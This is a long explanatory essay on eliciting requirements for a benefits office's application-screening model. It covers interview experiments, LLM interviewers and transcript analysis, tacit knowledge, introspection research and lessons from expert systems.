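- Maintain: each household has a decision within five working days (officer, second answer; legal basis unknown)
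  - Obstacle: an investigator's review takes longer than five days
- Avoid: a letter goes to the former home of someone who has fled violence (officer, third answer)
  - Obstacle: the application form doesn't ask about violence, so the model cannot recognise such cases

The obstacles suggest new requirements, such as adding a question to the form or having an officer read every flagged application before a letter goes out. The model also shows that the argument between departments affects the deadline, which the officer had not mentioned.

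Another method, i* (pronounced "i-star"), starts with people and departments and maps what each depends on the others for. Here the map would show that the officers rely on the investigators for a quick review, and that claimants rely on both for their money. It therefore suits disputes between departments, while KAOS is more convenient for refining goals into conditions that engineers can test. In any goal model, a mistake near the top affects everything below it. If the office cares as much about underpaid families as about debts, most of this fragment will need to change.

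The analyst can negotiate the open conflict by bringing both departments together and asking about the amounts at stake. The investigators might accept a telephone call first when the amount is under €200. If they refuse, the analyst should take the choice to whoever has the authority to make it, and record the decision and the reasons.

The analyst also asks the officer to confirm the relevant items. She might correct the deadline, or object to a written exception that dishonest claimants could exploit. Her approval would show only that the analyst had understood her. Zowghi and Coulin write that validation typically involves every stakeholder group and leads to more elicitation, so the investigators, the legal adviser and some claimants should see the model as well.

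### What practitioners do

Real projects are usually less thorough. For *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), Palomares, Franch and colleagues interviewed 24 experienced practitioners from 12 Swedish organisations, two of them public, about one finished project each. Twenty had used meetings or workshops, ten had used interviews and seven had read documents. Only two said that end users had taken part directly. One practitioner said it was hard to know whom to invite because the system was for the whole Swedish population.

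Half of the practitioners had trouble with needs that changed during the project, and ten said that stakeholders struggled to understand or express what they needed. In one case, a new system was supposed to do what the old one did, but nobody knew how the old one worked. The customer only realized what they wanted to change when they saw the new system in tests. Five practitioners reported conflicts between stakeholders but didn't rate them as especially serious. One said that the person with the money had decided in the end.

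For *Requirements Elicitation in Government Projects* (2024), Ren, Liu and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at two companies that built data displays for environmental and meteorological departments in Inner Mongolia, China. Department heads largely decided what the systems should do, and members of the public might have no direct part in the early work. Officials had other jobs to do and often described their needs vaguely. One developer said that confirming the requirements took several rounds, often lasting a month or two. Policy changes could then alter the requirements. Some leaders wanted to display things for which no data existed.

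Five of the 12 interviewees said that the needs of disabled users mattered, but only one reported that a project had considered them. Others blamed short deadlines and limited money. All the interviewees worked for suppliers, whose leaders had recommended them for interview, and the officials might have disagreed about who was being vague. Still, the study suggests that a public project can confirm its requirements several times without consulting many of the people it will affect. Some projects never produce a list of requirements to confirm. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) followed a public-sector machine-learning project for 15 months and found that its requirements existed only in unwritten form.

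### Methods adapted to AI

A benefits officer has no particular reason to mention who recorded the errors in old case files, although a model trained on those files will depend on it. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, compiled a catalogue of requirements for AI systems from published research and from guidelines by Google, Microsoft and Apple. It has six areas, which an analyst could turn into questions for the benefits office:

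| Area | Possible questions |
|---|---|
| User needs | Should the model decide anything or only advise? Is a missed overpayment worse than a needless check? |
| Model needs | Would the office give up some accuracy for a model that is easier to explain? |
| Data needs | Who recorded the past errors, and which claimants are missing from the files? |
| Feedback and user control | Who may overrule the model, and should it learn from their decisions? |
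| Explainability and trust | What must the office tell a claimant whose application the model flags? |
| Errors and failure | What should staff do when the model is wrong or unavailable? |

Ahmad and colleagues first tried the catalogue with three people who had built an app that reminds people with diabetes to stand up. The team had never discussed whether it was worse to remind someone who was already standing or to miss someone who had sat for too long. The project manager now thought needless reminders were worse, because they would make people stop using the app. This implied that the team should aim for precision, the share of reminders that are correct. The data scientist had been aiming for accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct. Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 3% of applications to a benefits office were fraudulent, a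 model that flagged none would be 97% accurate.

In *Requirements Elicitation in the Age of AI*, Ahmad, Arora and colleagues added two more projects, one to improve 360-degree video and one to check whether supermarkets had arranged their shelves as agreed. Eight experts took part across the three projects. Several found the catalogue useful as a checklist, and one thought parts of his team's system would have been different if they had started with it. But two of the projects were already well advanced, there was no comparison with ordinary interviews, and none of the systems belonged to a public authority making decisions about individuals.

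The researchers also tested only the areas of user, model and data needs. They left out user control, explanation and the handling of failures, which matter a great deal to someone whose benefit a model has delayed. Explanation may be especially difficult. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study at the lorry maker Daimler Truck, practitioners tried standard techniques on requirements for explanations. Some early requirements overlapped, were too vague to measure or were hard to test.

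The experts in the three projects disagreed about when to ask about errors. A machine-learning engineer said that teams start counting false alarms and misses only after they have trained and evaluated some models. A data scientist and the diabetes app's manager thought that a team should weigh false alarms against misses before starting, particularly in medicine. Both views could be right in a benefits office, because nobody can know the error rates in advance, but the officer could say in her first interview how bad a week without money is compared with a debt of €500.

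## How much of what matters do interviews find?

The interview with the benefits officer produced an aim, a deadline, an exception and a dispute between departments, but the analyst cannot tell what else the officer would have said if asked other questions. To measure how much an interview misses, researchers need a complete list of what the interviewer could have found. They usually invent a client, write the list themselves and count how many items each interviewer finds.

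### The case for structured interviews

Browne and Rogich (2001), in *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, remarked that surprisingly little research had measured how well elicitation techniques work. Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, combined the studies they could find. Interviews, especially structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, in which people arrange concepts from their work into groups, tended to be less effective, as did ranking and thinking aloud. The analyst's experience didn't appear to matter.

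The evidence behind these conclusions was thin. For *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, Dieste and Juristo (2011) found 564 publications and used 26 of them. These described 30 studies, which tested 43 techniques and measured 50 different outcomes, so researchers had seldom compared the same two techniques in the same way. The reviewers drew 17 findings from 100 separate results.

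*Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, by Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, explains that the reviewers could not use meta-analysis, the standard way to pool results, because it needs repeated experiments with published averages and variances. Instead, they grouped techniques that seemed alike and counted the studies for and against each finding. For example, they treated "free elicitation", a term from marketing research, as another name for an interview. The update added 13 studies, and interviews still looked like the most effective technique in most situations, although laddering and card sorting were sometimes more efficient. Each of the five new findings rested on only two or three studies. The update also overturned an earlier finding that laddering sessions last about as long as unstructured interviews.

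In 1990 Agarwal and Tanniru asked 30 people to find out the rules an expert used to make decisions. Aranda, Dieste and colleagues report in *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* that novices with a structured interview did better than both novices and experienced analysts who improvised their questions. Structure might help because prepared questions can raise subjects that the client would not think to mention, and they spare the interviewer from inventing the next question while listening to an answer. But the researchers scored the interviews by counting rules, which favors prepared questions because they help an interviewer cover many subjects.

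In *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, Carrizo, Dieste and López collected the weaknesses that researchers had reported in five interview experiments, including artificial laboratory settings, people playing roles, a single session and a single type of problem. Structured interviews had performed better overall, but Carrizo and colleagues thought there were too few experiments to combine the results rigorously.

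### Twelve experiments with a complete answer key

Aranda and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on the question. Starting in 2007, they tested 124 people in 12 quasi-experiments, a design they needed because researchers cannot assign years of experience at random. Most participants were master's students in software engineering in Madrid, many with industry experience, and 21 were attending a requirements engineering conference.

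The researchers first agreed on a list of requirements, concepts and processes that fully described each of two systems. The list had 51 items for a battery recycling plant's control system, which few participants would know anything about, and 54 for a text messaging system. Three researchers learned the lists and played the client. Each participant either interviewed a client alone for up to 30 minutes or joined a group interview lasting up to 60 minutes. The clients answered every question as fully as they could and were not allowed to lie. Participants then had up to 90 minutes to write down everything they had learned, and a researcher checked their reports against the list.

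On average, the reports contained 26.7% of the items for the recycling plant and 26.9% for the messaging system, or about 14 items in each case. These clients knew all the answers and could easily put them into words, so the interviewers missed almost three-quarters of the items mainly because they didn't ask, didn't understand or didn't write the answer down.

Thirty minutes is short for an interview, but lack of time probably explains only part of the result. The researchers had simplified both systems so that people could understand them quickly, and most participants finished early. When the researchers tested whether a second session would help, it made no difference. Still, most participants said they would have held more interviews if they could.

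The choice of client made a large difference, even though the clients had all learned the same descriptions. Aranda and colleagues estimated the effect at 18 to 26 percentage points, depending on how they calculated it. If that is typical, what a benefits office learns from interviewing one officer depends heavily on which officer it picks.

The 12 experiments also varied in language, format and the participants' recent training. Before combining them, the researchers estimated the effect of each factor and subtracted it from the scores. The main conclusions were the same without these adjustments. A more basic limit is that only one researcher marked each experiment, and could give credit only for what participants had put in their reports.

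The list also left out much of what a public body would need to specify. Because the systems were simple, Aranda and colleagues did not test whether interviewers found objectives, business rules or stakeholders, and they excluded requirements about qualities such as speed and security. The 27% therefore covers only facts about a small system. Analysts on a real project might find a much larger share, because they would interview more people, read the law and return with further questions. But their clients would be busier and less frank, and would know only part of the answer.

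### Experience, familiarity and the decision to stop

Hiring a more experienced interviewer may not solve the problem. For the recycling plant, Aranda and colleagues found that years spent interviewing, working on requirements, developing software and working in industry together explained 2% of the variation in scores. For the messaging system, scores were 4.4 points higher for each extra year of interviewing and 2.6 points lower for each extra year in industry. But the analysis covered only 29 people, and neither result reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

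Earlier experiments had suggested the same thing. In a 1998 study of 20 people by Marakas and Elam, experienced analysts identified only about 3% more requirements than students did. One reason may be that interviewers rarely get useful feedback. An analyst who never hears about a missed requirement, or hears about it from a developer two years later, has little chance to connect it with a question they failed to ask.

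Experience may still protect against very poor interviews. In both domains, the lowest scores among people with more years of requirements work were higher than the lowest scores among those with fewer. A public body that can afford only one round of interviews might reasonably pay for an experienced analyst, even if analysts with ten years' experience find no more on average than beginners.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help more. Hadar and colleagues, whose work Aranda and colleagues summarise, ran an experiment with 27 people and repeated it with 31. Analysts who knew the subject communicated better with stakeholders and produced more complete and correct requirements. But some were overconfident or short of time and skipped questions that seemed to have obvious answers. A former caseworker interviewing benefits officers would know to ask about rent dates, but might not ask what the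 office means by an error.

Analysts also have to decide when they have asked enough. Pitts and Browne (2004), in *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation*, studied the rules of thumb, or stopping rules, that 54 practising analysts used to decide this. The analysts had an average of 11 years' experience. Aranda and colleagues read the results as showing that years of experience had no influence on the number, breadth or depth of the requirements the analysts gathered.

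The rules analysts use to decide when to stop interviewing can easily mislead them. An analyst might stop after covering a mental list of topics, or when the last few answers have added nothing new. But a mental list cannot include a topic the analyst hasn't thought of, and answers soon become repetitive if the questions all concern the same thing. After four officers have described overpayments, a fifth may add nothing, and the analyst may conclude that the work is done even though nobody has mentioned families who receive too little. A list that someone else drew up, such as the catalogue of AI requirements by Ahmad and colleagues, gives the analyst a reason to continue.

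### Interviews conducted by AI

Language models can ask questions cheaply and at any hour, so an office could use one to interview all its staff. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they interview. The researchers cut 101 full descriptions of websites to short requests, averaging 22 words each, and listed the 632 details they had removed, which they called implicit requirements. For example, a request might mention a search function but leave out what people could search by.

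A second language model played the client and revealed a missing detail only when the interviewer asked a relevant question. To check whether this was realistic, the researchers replayed 33 interviews with the simulated client in place of the human interviewees. The simulated client and the humans agreed fairly well about when to disclose a requirement, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

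Seven models each interviewed the client for up to 20 turns. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of the implicit requirements, and the others found between 8% and 19%. The models also had trouble stopping at the right point. GPT-5.2 used almost all its turns and found 13%, while GLM-4.7 stopped after about four and found slightly more. No model found more than about 1% of the requirements about visual style.

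In a second study, *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave the models a tree of things to ask about, which a program had built from other website descriptions. The top level divided requirements into interaction, content and style. Below these were functions such as search, and below those were details such as filters and sorting rules, each with a question attached. During the interview, the program chose the most promising detail, had the model ask about it, and dropped whole branches when the client showed no interest in them.

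The table compares the two studies. The first two columns of figures come from interviews in which the models improvised, and the last comes from interviews in which they had the list.

| Model | Average turns, improvised | Requirements found, improvised | Requirements found with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 63% |
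| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 69% (GPT-5.1) |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 63% |

Every model improved greatly, and the differences between them shrank. The low scores in the first study therefore came more from how the researchers set up the interviews than from any fixed limit of the models. Laboratories have since released stronger models, which may need less help. The results also resemble the older finding that novices with a structured interview to follow did better than experienced analysts.

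The list had an advantage that a public body might not be able to reproduce. Its three main branches were the categories the researchers had used to sort the answer key. The program had also learned from descriptions in the same collection as the test cases, although not from the test cases themselves. This gave it information about the kinds of detail a client was likely to want. That is fair preparation for a firm that builds websites, because its next client will probably resemble earlier ones. The benefits office is commissioning its first model to select applications and has no such collection. It could build part of a list from the law, past complaints and other agencies' published records, but these wouldn't necessarily include a case like that of a claimant who has fled violence without her bank statements.

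Telling GPT-5.1 about common interviewing mistakes, a much simpler form of help, also raised the share of requirements it found, from 13% when it improvised to 52%. The researchers took this idea from *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025), which studied single questions instead of whole interviews. With little guidance, GPT-4o wrote follow-up questions that members of the public rated about as highly as those of trained interviewers. When Shen and colleagues told it to avoid a particular mistake, such as accepting an unclear answer, raters preferred its question to a human analyst's in 68% of 128 pairs.

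This comparison involved only one analyst, and nobody put the new questions to an interviewee, so it cannot show what the answers would have revealed. It does suggest that people often ask poor questions, since the analyst judged 27 of the 30 questions examined from the original interviews to be ambiguous, although the interviewers had training and at least two years of industry experience.

There is less evidence from complete interviews with real people. In the second study by Jin and colleagues, six students played clients and gave the interviewer with the list an effectiveness rating of 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the next best. Singhal and colleagues gave untrained human interviewers an AI assistant and extracted an average of 47.5 goals from their transcripts, against 38.6 from those of trained interviewers without one. But the assisted interviews were much longer and produced fewer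 goals per turn, and the researchers considered the comparison of breadth inconclusive.

### What AI finds in a transcript

A human can also conduct the interview and leave the analysis to a model. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, tried this at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. They used 12 real interviews of about an hour each, in which staff described their work and what they would like to automate. They first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to list the requirements that staff had explicitly stated.

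At the best of four settings, the model found every explicit requirement in 12 hours of conversation. It listed 22 requirements, of which 73% were correct, which implies that the conversations contained only about 16. The earlier program by Sharfuddin and Breaux found a smaller share, but it used an older model and a broader definition of a requirement.

In most of its errors, the model recorded a request to automate a task when staff had only mentioned doing it by hand, although its instructions forbade this. The same error could be serious in a benefits office. An officer might explain that she telephones claimants before sending a letter, and that this takes time. The model might then record that she wants the letters sent automatically, and one would go to the home of the violent partner.

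Sivakumar and colleagues next asked the model to infer latent requirements, which they define as plausible uses of software that nobody had asked for. The model produced 104 suggestions from a description of the company's tools. Two experts at the company judged that, on average, 75% would save time. The two agreed only moderately with each other, and they often complained that the suggestions gave too little technical detail or required a tool to do something it couldn't.

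These suggestions could be useful in a second round of interviews, since the experts found many of them novel. But the 75% is the share of ideas that looked useful to two people, and nobody knows how many other latent requirements the model missed. The researchers also accept that their definition should consider whether a suggestion is lawful, ethical and acceptable to stakeholders. A public body would have to settle these questions before treating an inferred requirement as one of its aims.

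### Aims that no answer key contains

In the experiments with an answer key, the score is the share of listed items that the interviewer finds. The list has to be complete before the interview starts, and the client's wishes cannot change during it. This is reasonable for a messaging system that researchers have already described, but not for Lindblom's car buyer, who noticed only while comparing cars that looks mattered. A list of the buyer's requirements made the day before would have left out looks, so a salesperson who helped the buyer recognise their importance would have earned no credit.

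Suppose an interviewer asks the director of the benefits office whether the model should also look for families who receive too little. A real director might never have considered this, and might take it to the city council. But the simulated client in REQELICITGYM has instructions to say politely that it doesn't care about anything missing from its list, so the interviewer would have wasted a turn. Jin and colleagues propose training AI interviewers with rewards based partly on how much of the list they cover. Training with this client would discourage questions that might lead someone to form a new aim.

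Answer keys also assume one right answer. The officers and the investigators still disagree about telephoning claimants first, so a researcher who put either side's procedure in the key would be settling the dispute for them. The keys count every item equally too, so an interviewer who missed the exception for people fleeing violence would be marked down no more than one who missed a preference about screen layout.

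Aranda and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that the analyst and the stakeholders create requirements together in less controlled settings, and they limit their results to interviews where one person asks and the other answers. Some requirements appear only after people have seen a working system, so a score based on the first interview can't include them.

An office without a complete list of requirements to check against can still estimate roughly how many its interviews have missed, using a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose two analysts work separately, each finds 20 requirements, and 10 appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of what the first one found. If she also found half of all the requirements, there are 40 in total, and the two analysts together have found 30. The estimate assumes that all requirements are equally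 easy to find, but both analysts tend to hear the obvious ones, so it will usually be too low. If both spoke only to officers who worry about overpayments, their lists might match almost perfectly, and the office would wrongly conclude that it had found nearly everything.

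## What do experienced staff know that they cannot put into words?

Two analysts who compare their lists will both have missed whatever the officers never mention. An experienced officer might glance at an application and rightly decide to phone the claimant, but be able to explain only that something about the form felt wrong. An analyst can't turn that explanation into a specification that a developer could test.

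A better question may bring out tacit knowledge that someone has left unsaid, but not knowledge they have no words for. Some software researchers use the term more broadly. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) applies it to anything a customer knows but doesn't pass on to the analyst, for whatever reason, which would include a secret.

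### Polanyi's claim and Collins's three kinds

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. But he noted that witnesses could communicate much of what they knew about a face when police showed them collections of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. The witnesses still couldn't say how they matched the pictures to their memory. An analyst could try something similar by showing the officer pairs of old applications and asking which she would check.

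Zappavigna (2007) thinks Polanyi underrates language. In her view, speakers express more than they realise through grammatical patterns they use without noticing, and she piloted an interview method that targets those patterns. In the benefits office, an officer might say that a strange form "gets looked at". The phrase leaves out who looks at it and what they look for, and an alert interviewer could ask about both.

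In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, assume everyone knows it or don't realise it matters. The officers' private list of landlords whose letters they distrust is an example. A better interview could recover most of this knowledge if the officers have no reason to hide it.

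Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist stays upright by turning so that, for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner. Similarly, an officer on the telephone may hear from a claimant's voice that he is reading out someone else's answers. An interview could establish that she listens for this, but it wouldn't teach anyone else to hear it. A specification may not need to include the skill itself, but it does need to record that officers rely on it, so that nobody designs a system that eliminates the call.

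Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. To ride in traffic, a cyclist has to know when drivers will give way, which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins argued that people learn this only by taking part in the community. In a benefits office, such knowledge might include a shared sense of what counts as a good reason for a late claim. An interviewer can collect examples and rough rules, but these won't settle every unusual case, and they will go out of date as the officers' views change.

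### Four questions about a piece of knowledge

Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues proposed a more practical scheme, which Ferrari and colleagues adapt to interviews. It asks four questions about a piece of knowledge:

- Is it relevant to the system?
- Is it expressible, meaning that the person could put it into words?
- Have they articulated it, meaning that they have actually said it?
- Is it accessible, meaning that someone can use it in reasoning or action?

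The last question can have different answers for the officer and the analyst. An officer may use something every day without being able to express it, and an analyst may hear every word of an explanation and still not understand it. The scheme sorts relevant knowledge into four cases:

| Case | Answers | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The officer has articulated it, and the analyst can use it | Households should have a decision within five working days |
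| Known unknown | The officer hasn't articulated it, but the analyst suspects that she knows it | Officers must have some way of choosing which application to open first |
| Unknown known | The officer can use it but hasn't articulated it, and the analyst doesn't suspect that it exists | One local employer always issues payslips late, so a missing payslip from there means little |
| Unknown unknown | Neither can use it | Another department deletes old bank statements, so honest applications from past years look incomplete |

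The analyst can deal with a known unknown by asking about it, and with an unknown unknown by finding another person or document. Unknown knowns are harder because the officer has the answer but nothing prompts the analyst to ask for it. *Unknown knowns* (2011) gives four reasons why people do not share such knowledge. They may see an advantage in keeping quiet, fail to realise its value, try to explain it and fail, or not realise that they have it. The payslip example probably involves the second reason, and an analyst could uncover the knowledge by asking about the last time the officer ignored a missing payslip.

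### Confident explanations that are wrong

When an officer can't explain a decision, the analyst at least knows that something is missing. But an officer might also give a fluent explanation that is wrong. Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case for this worry in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, chose the one they thought was the best quality and explained their choice. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

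Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general theories about what influences people, not memories of what went through their minds. They admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. That may be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the analyst much. If officers are stricter with the last application before lunch, this affects claimants whether or not the officers could have noticed the cause.

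Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the reliability of a report depends on when and how someone asks for it. People can report what they are paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory. If a researcher asks later, or asks about reasons or general methods, people often have to infer an answer. Reports made during a task should therefore be more reliable than later explanations. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before placing each card in a pile, and they followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

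Sorting cards is much simpler than judging a benefit claim. Ericsson and Simon also accept that reports can be incomplete. People report less of a skill once practice has made it automatic, and they tend to stop talking when the task is demanding. Thinking aloud may therefore work worst for the most experienced officers and the hardest cases. It is still worth trying, because what people report can be accurate even if they omit a lot.

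People can also be quite good at describing their own choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw the same choices were less accurate, which suggests that the participants weren't just working out their reasons from their behaviour. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

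These participants chose what they liked with the attributes in front of them, and they described their method soon afterwards. Officials apply rules to other people's cases and may have to explain their decisions weeks later. English magistrates, who decide whether defendants wait for their next hearing at home or in custody, are a closer comparison. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, found that a simple rule that used little of the available information and based each prediction on one factor predicted their decisions better than two models that weighed many factors. Some magistrates relied on factors that bail law does not include but didn't report them as influential.

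According to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, Dhami gave more than 80 magistrates 27 hypothetical cases and repeated seven with only the name changed. More than two-thirds were inconsistent on at least one. All the magistrates were highly confident, and the more experienced differed little from the less experienced. An analyst who interviewed them about their reasons could easily have heard a clear, confident account that didn't match their decisions.

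### What happened when developers tried to write expertise down

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, AI developers tested on a large scale whether they could get expertise out of people by asking. They built expert systems, which applied if-then rules to a case, and "knowledge engineers" got the rules mainly from specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the pioneers, called knowledge acquisition the field's critical bottleneck. Writing a program that could follow rules was comparatively easy, but a specialist had to supply the rules a few at a time, see the program go wrong on a new case, and add exceptions that might conflict with earlier rules.

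Knowledge engineers tried many ways to speed this up. They asked specialists to think aloud, sort cards or explain how two of three cases differed from the third. At Stanford University, Randall Davis wrote a program that helped a specialist trace a wrong conclusion back to a faulty or missing rule. It worked with MYCIN, a system with several hundred rules about bacterial infections.

In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's treatment recommendations acceptable, and no member of Stanford's own faculty scored higher. Interviews can evidently capture a great deal of expertise in a narrow field. But *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) repeats the common criticism that early expert systems were brittle, expensive to maintain and continually in need of experts. A brittle system fails badly on cases slightly outside its rules, where a person would use common sense.

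The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork in American expert-system laboratories in 1986 and described it in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). She found that knowledge engineers relied on interviews, often with a single expert, and seldom watched experts at work. They tended to treat what the expert told them as the knowledge itself. This left out what the expert took for granted, what colleagues contributed and any difference between the expert's account and what actually happened. When the interviews went badly, the engineers were inclined to blame the experts for being inarticulate. Forsythe thought this narrow idea of knowledge helped explain why the systems were brittle.

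Rules drawn from interviews can also go out of date. The computer manufacturer Digital used a system called XCON to check that customers' orders contained the right parts, and its staff had to change about half of the system's rules every year. New products would have forced many of those changes even if the original interviews had been perfect. A benefits office would similarly have to update its rules whenever the law changed.

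### Watching, joining in and noticing confusion

Forsythe's criticism suggests that analysts should watch people work. Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) did this in *Knowns and Unknowns* at DNV, whose surveyors inspect ships and certify that they may sail. The surveyors are not public officials, but they also apply detailed rules to individual cases. DNV was replacing the surveyors' software. Its developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and then tested features with them online every two or three months. The researchers interviewed nine people and spent more than 80 hours following surveyors through storage tanks and up crane towers. They dressed like the crew and felt more like apprentices than researchers.

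They saw a good deal that the developers didn't know:

- The surveyors had short, unpredictable breaks, such as when the crew had to test a tank for gas. They could have recorded problems in the software then, but the menus took too many taps, so they took photographs or wrote notes by hand.
- DNV had added a chat function so that it could save surveyors' advice to one another. They used it for simple questions and telephoned about anything complicated.
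- Surveyors planned the day with the captain, often over coffee, and gathered around a checklist on paper or on a laptop. The developers didn't know that their software helped surveyors win the crew's cooperation.
- One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding to check all the lights certified for explosive environments, and went on to find numerous problems. He called it a "gut feeling". Surveyors picked up clues from fresh paint, an untidy deck or a tense crew.

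Most of these discoveries don't prove that staff knew things they couldn't put into words. A surveyor can say that a menu takes too many taps, and an interviewer who asked about the last inspection step by step might have heard about it. Only the surveyor with the gut feeling seems to have had knowledge he couldn't explain. Watching him showed the researchers when he used his skill and what the software must not interrupt, but it didn't teach them the skill. The study didn't compare observation with improved interviews or measure whether observation led to better software. Still, a few days of watching uncovered basic facts that a workshop of 50 people had missed, so a benefits office could reasonably try observation before approving a specification.

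Apprenticeship reveals more, because an experienced officer can correct the analyst's mistakes and may then mention things she would never have thought to explain. But the surveyor believed his knowledge took years of experience to learn. An analyst who processes claims for a fortnight will probably learn about awkward forms and interruptions, but little about recognising a doubtful application.

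Analysts can also get more from ordinary interviews by paying attention to confusing answers. Ferrari and colleagues held 34 interviews in which one analyst asked software engineers and specialists in fields such as medicine and public administration about software they would like. They picked out 232 remarks that the analyst had found ambiguous, and judged that 96% of those by specialists and 91% of those by software engineers had led to something previously unstated.

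In one interview, a doctor wanted a program that would help general practitioners diagnose skin conditions. He said the main problem was that they sent too many patients to dermatologists. Later he described patients to whom they had prescribed the wrong drug. When the analyst pointed out that this was a different problem, the doctor hesitated for ten seconds, then said the main objective was to help general practitioners recognise when a condition might be severe, not to reduce the number of referrals.

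That discovery would have changed the whole specification, but it was unusual. Only 8% of the specialists' ambiguous remarks revealed an unstated goal, and another 1% revealed a goal that neither person had been aware of. Most of the remarks revealed facts about the specialist's field. The researchers also judged their own interviews and warn that the work was not a rigorous empirical study.

The technique depends on the analyst noticing the confusion. If an officer says "income" and means income after rent, an analyst who assumes she means wages has no reason to ask. Ferrari and Gnesi (2018) found in *Interview review* that going over interviews afterwards exposed many ambiguities that had gone unnoticed. A benefits office could do the same cheaply by having a second analyst listen to the recordings.

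### Learning the skill from case records

Machine learning offers a way around the bottleneck, because a model can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared a plant expert's rules for diagnosing soybean diseases with rules that a program derived from a few hundred diagnosed cases. On new cases, the program's rules ranked the correct disease first about 98% of the time, against about 72% for the expert's. Computers can now also recognise faces, which was Polanyi's example of something people can't explain. So a model trained on the benefits office's files could plausibly learn some of what makes the officer pick up the telephone.

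The model can learn only from what the files contain. The officer who accepted an application from a woman fleeing violence may have recorded only that the bank statements were missing and that she approved the claim. A model trained on enough files like that could learn that missing statements don't matter. Officials often leave out their reasons even when the law requires them. Observers collected data on 742 hearings in England for JUSTICE's *Remand Decision Making in the Magistrates Court* (2023) and found that decision makers rarely gave reasons.

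Large language models have also learned from a vast amount of other text, and they can apply words such as "reasonable" sensibly to situations that nobody has described before. This challenges Collins's view that only members of a society can acquire its collective knowledge. But a model that has learned how the public uses a phrase such as "good reason" may not use it as this office does, especially if the officers have discussed its meaning but never written it down.

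An AI model that copied the staff perfectly might still copy something the institution should not want. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* tested two explanations of bail decisions in two courts. A simple rule predicted the decisions better than a model based on due process principles, because the judges relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided. Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. An AI model trained on the courts' records could be highly accurate by learning to rely on them too. Its accuracy would measure how well it reproduced the judges' practice, which no legislature would choose as the aim of a bail hearing.

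The benefits office has the same problem with its list of distrusted landlords, which may reflect real forgeries, one bad experience years ago or a prejudice against a neighbourhood. If an officer writes it down, the legal adviser can ask for the evidence and the director can decide whether to keep the list. But a model could learn the pattern from old files, and those landlords' tenants might then wait longer for their money without the adviser or the director ever having seen the list.

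## Do past decisions show an institution's aims better than its statements?

If a model can learn a distrust of certain landlords from old case files, an analyst can search the files for such patterns deliberately. The benefits office has years of records of which applications its officers checked and which they let through. An analyst can use these records to estimate what the officers gave weight to, and compare that with what they said in interviews. Economists have mostly studied road agencies this way, because these agencies choose from lists of projects and often record each one's expected costs and benefits.

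### Why answers and decisions differ

In "The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations" (1961), the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished official goals from operative ones. Official goals are the general purposes stated in an organisation's charter, annual reports and public statements. Operative goals are the ends it pursues through its actual operating policies. Perrow thought official goals were vague on purpose and left out how the organisation chooses between competing aims. The benefits office's official goal might be to pay the right money to the right people, while its overtime rules and monthly reports might show that it mainly tries to clear the backlog.

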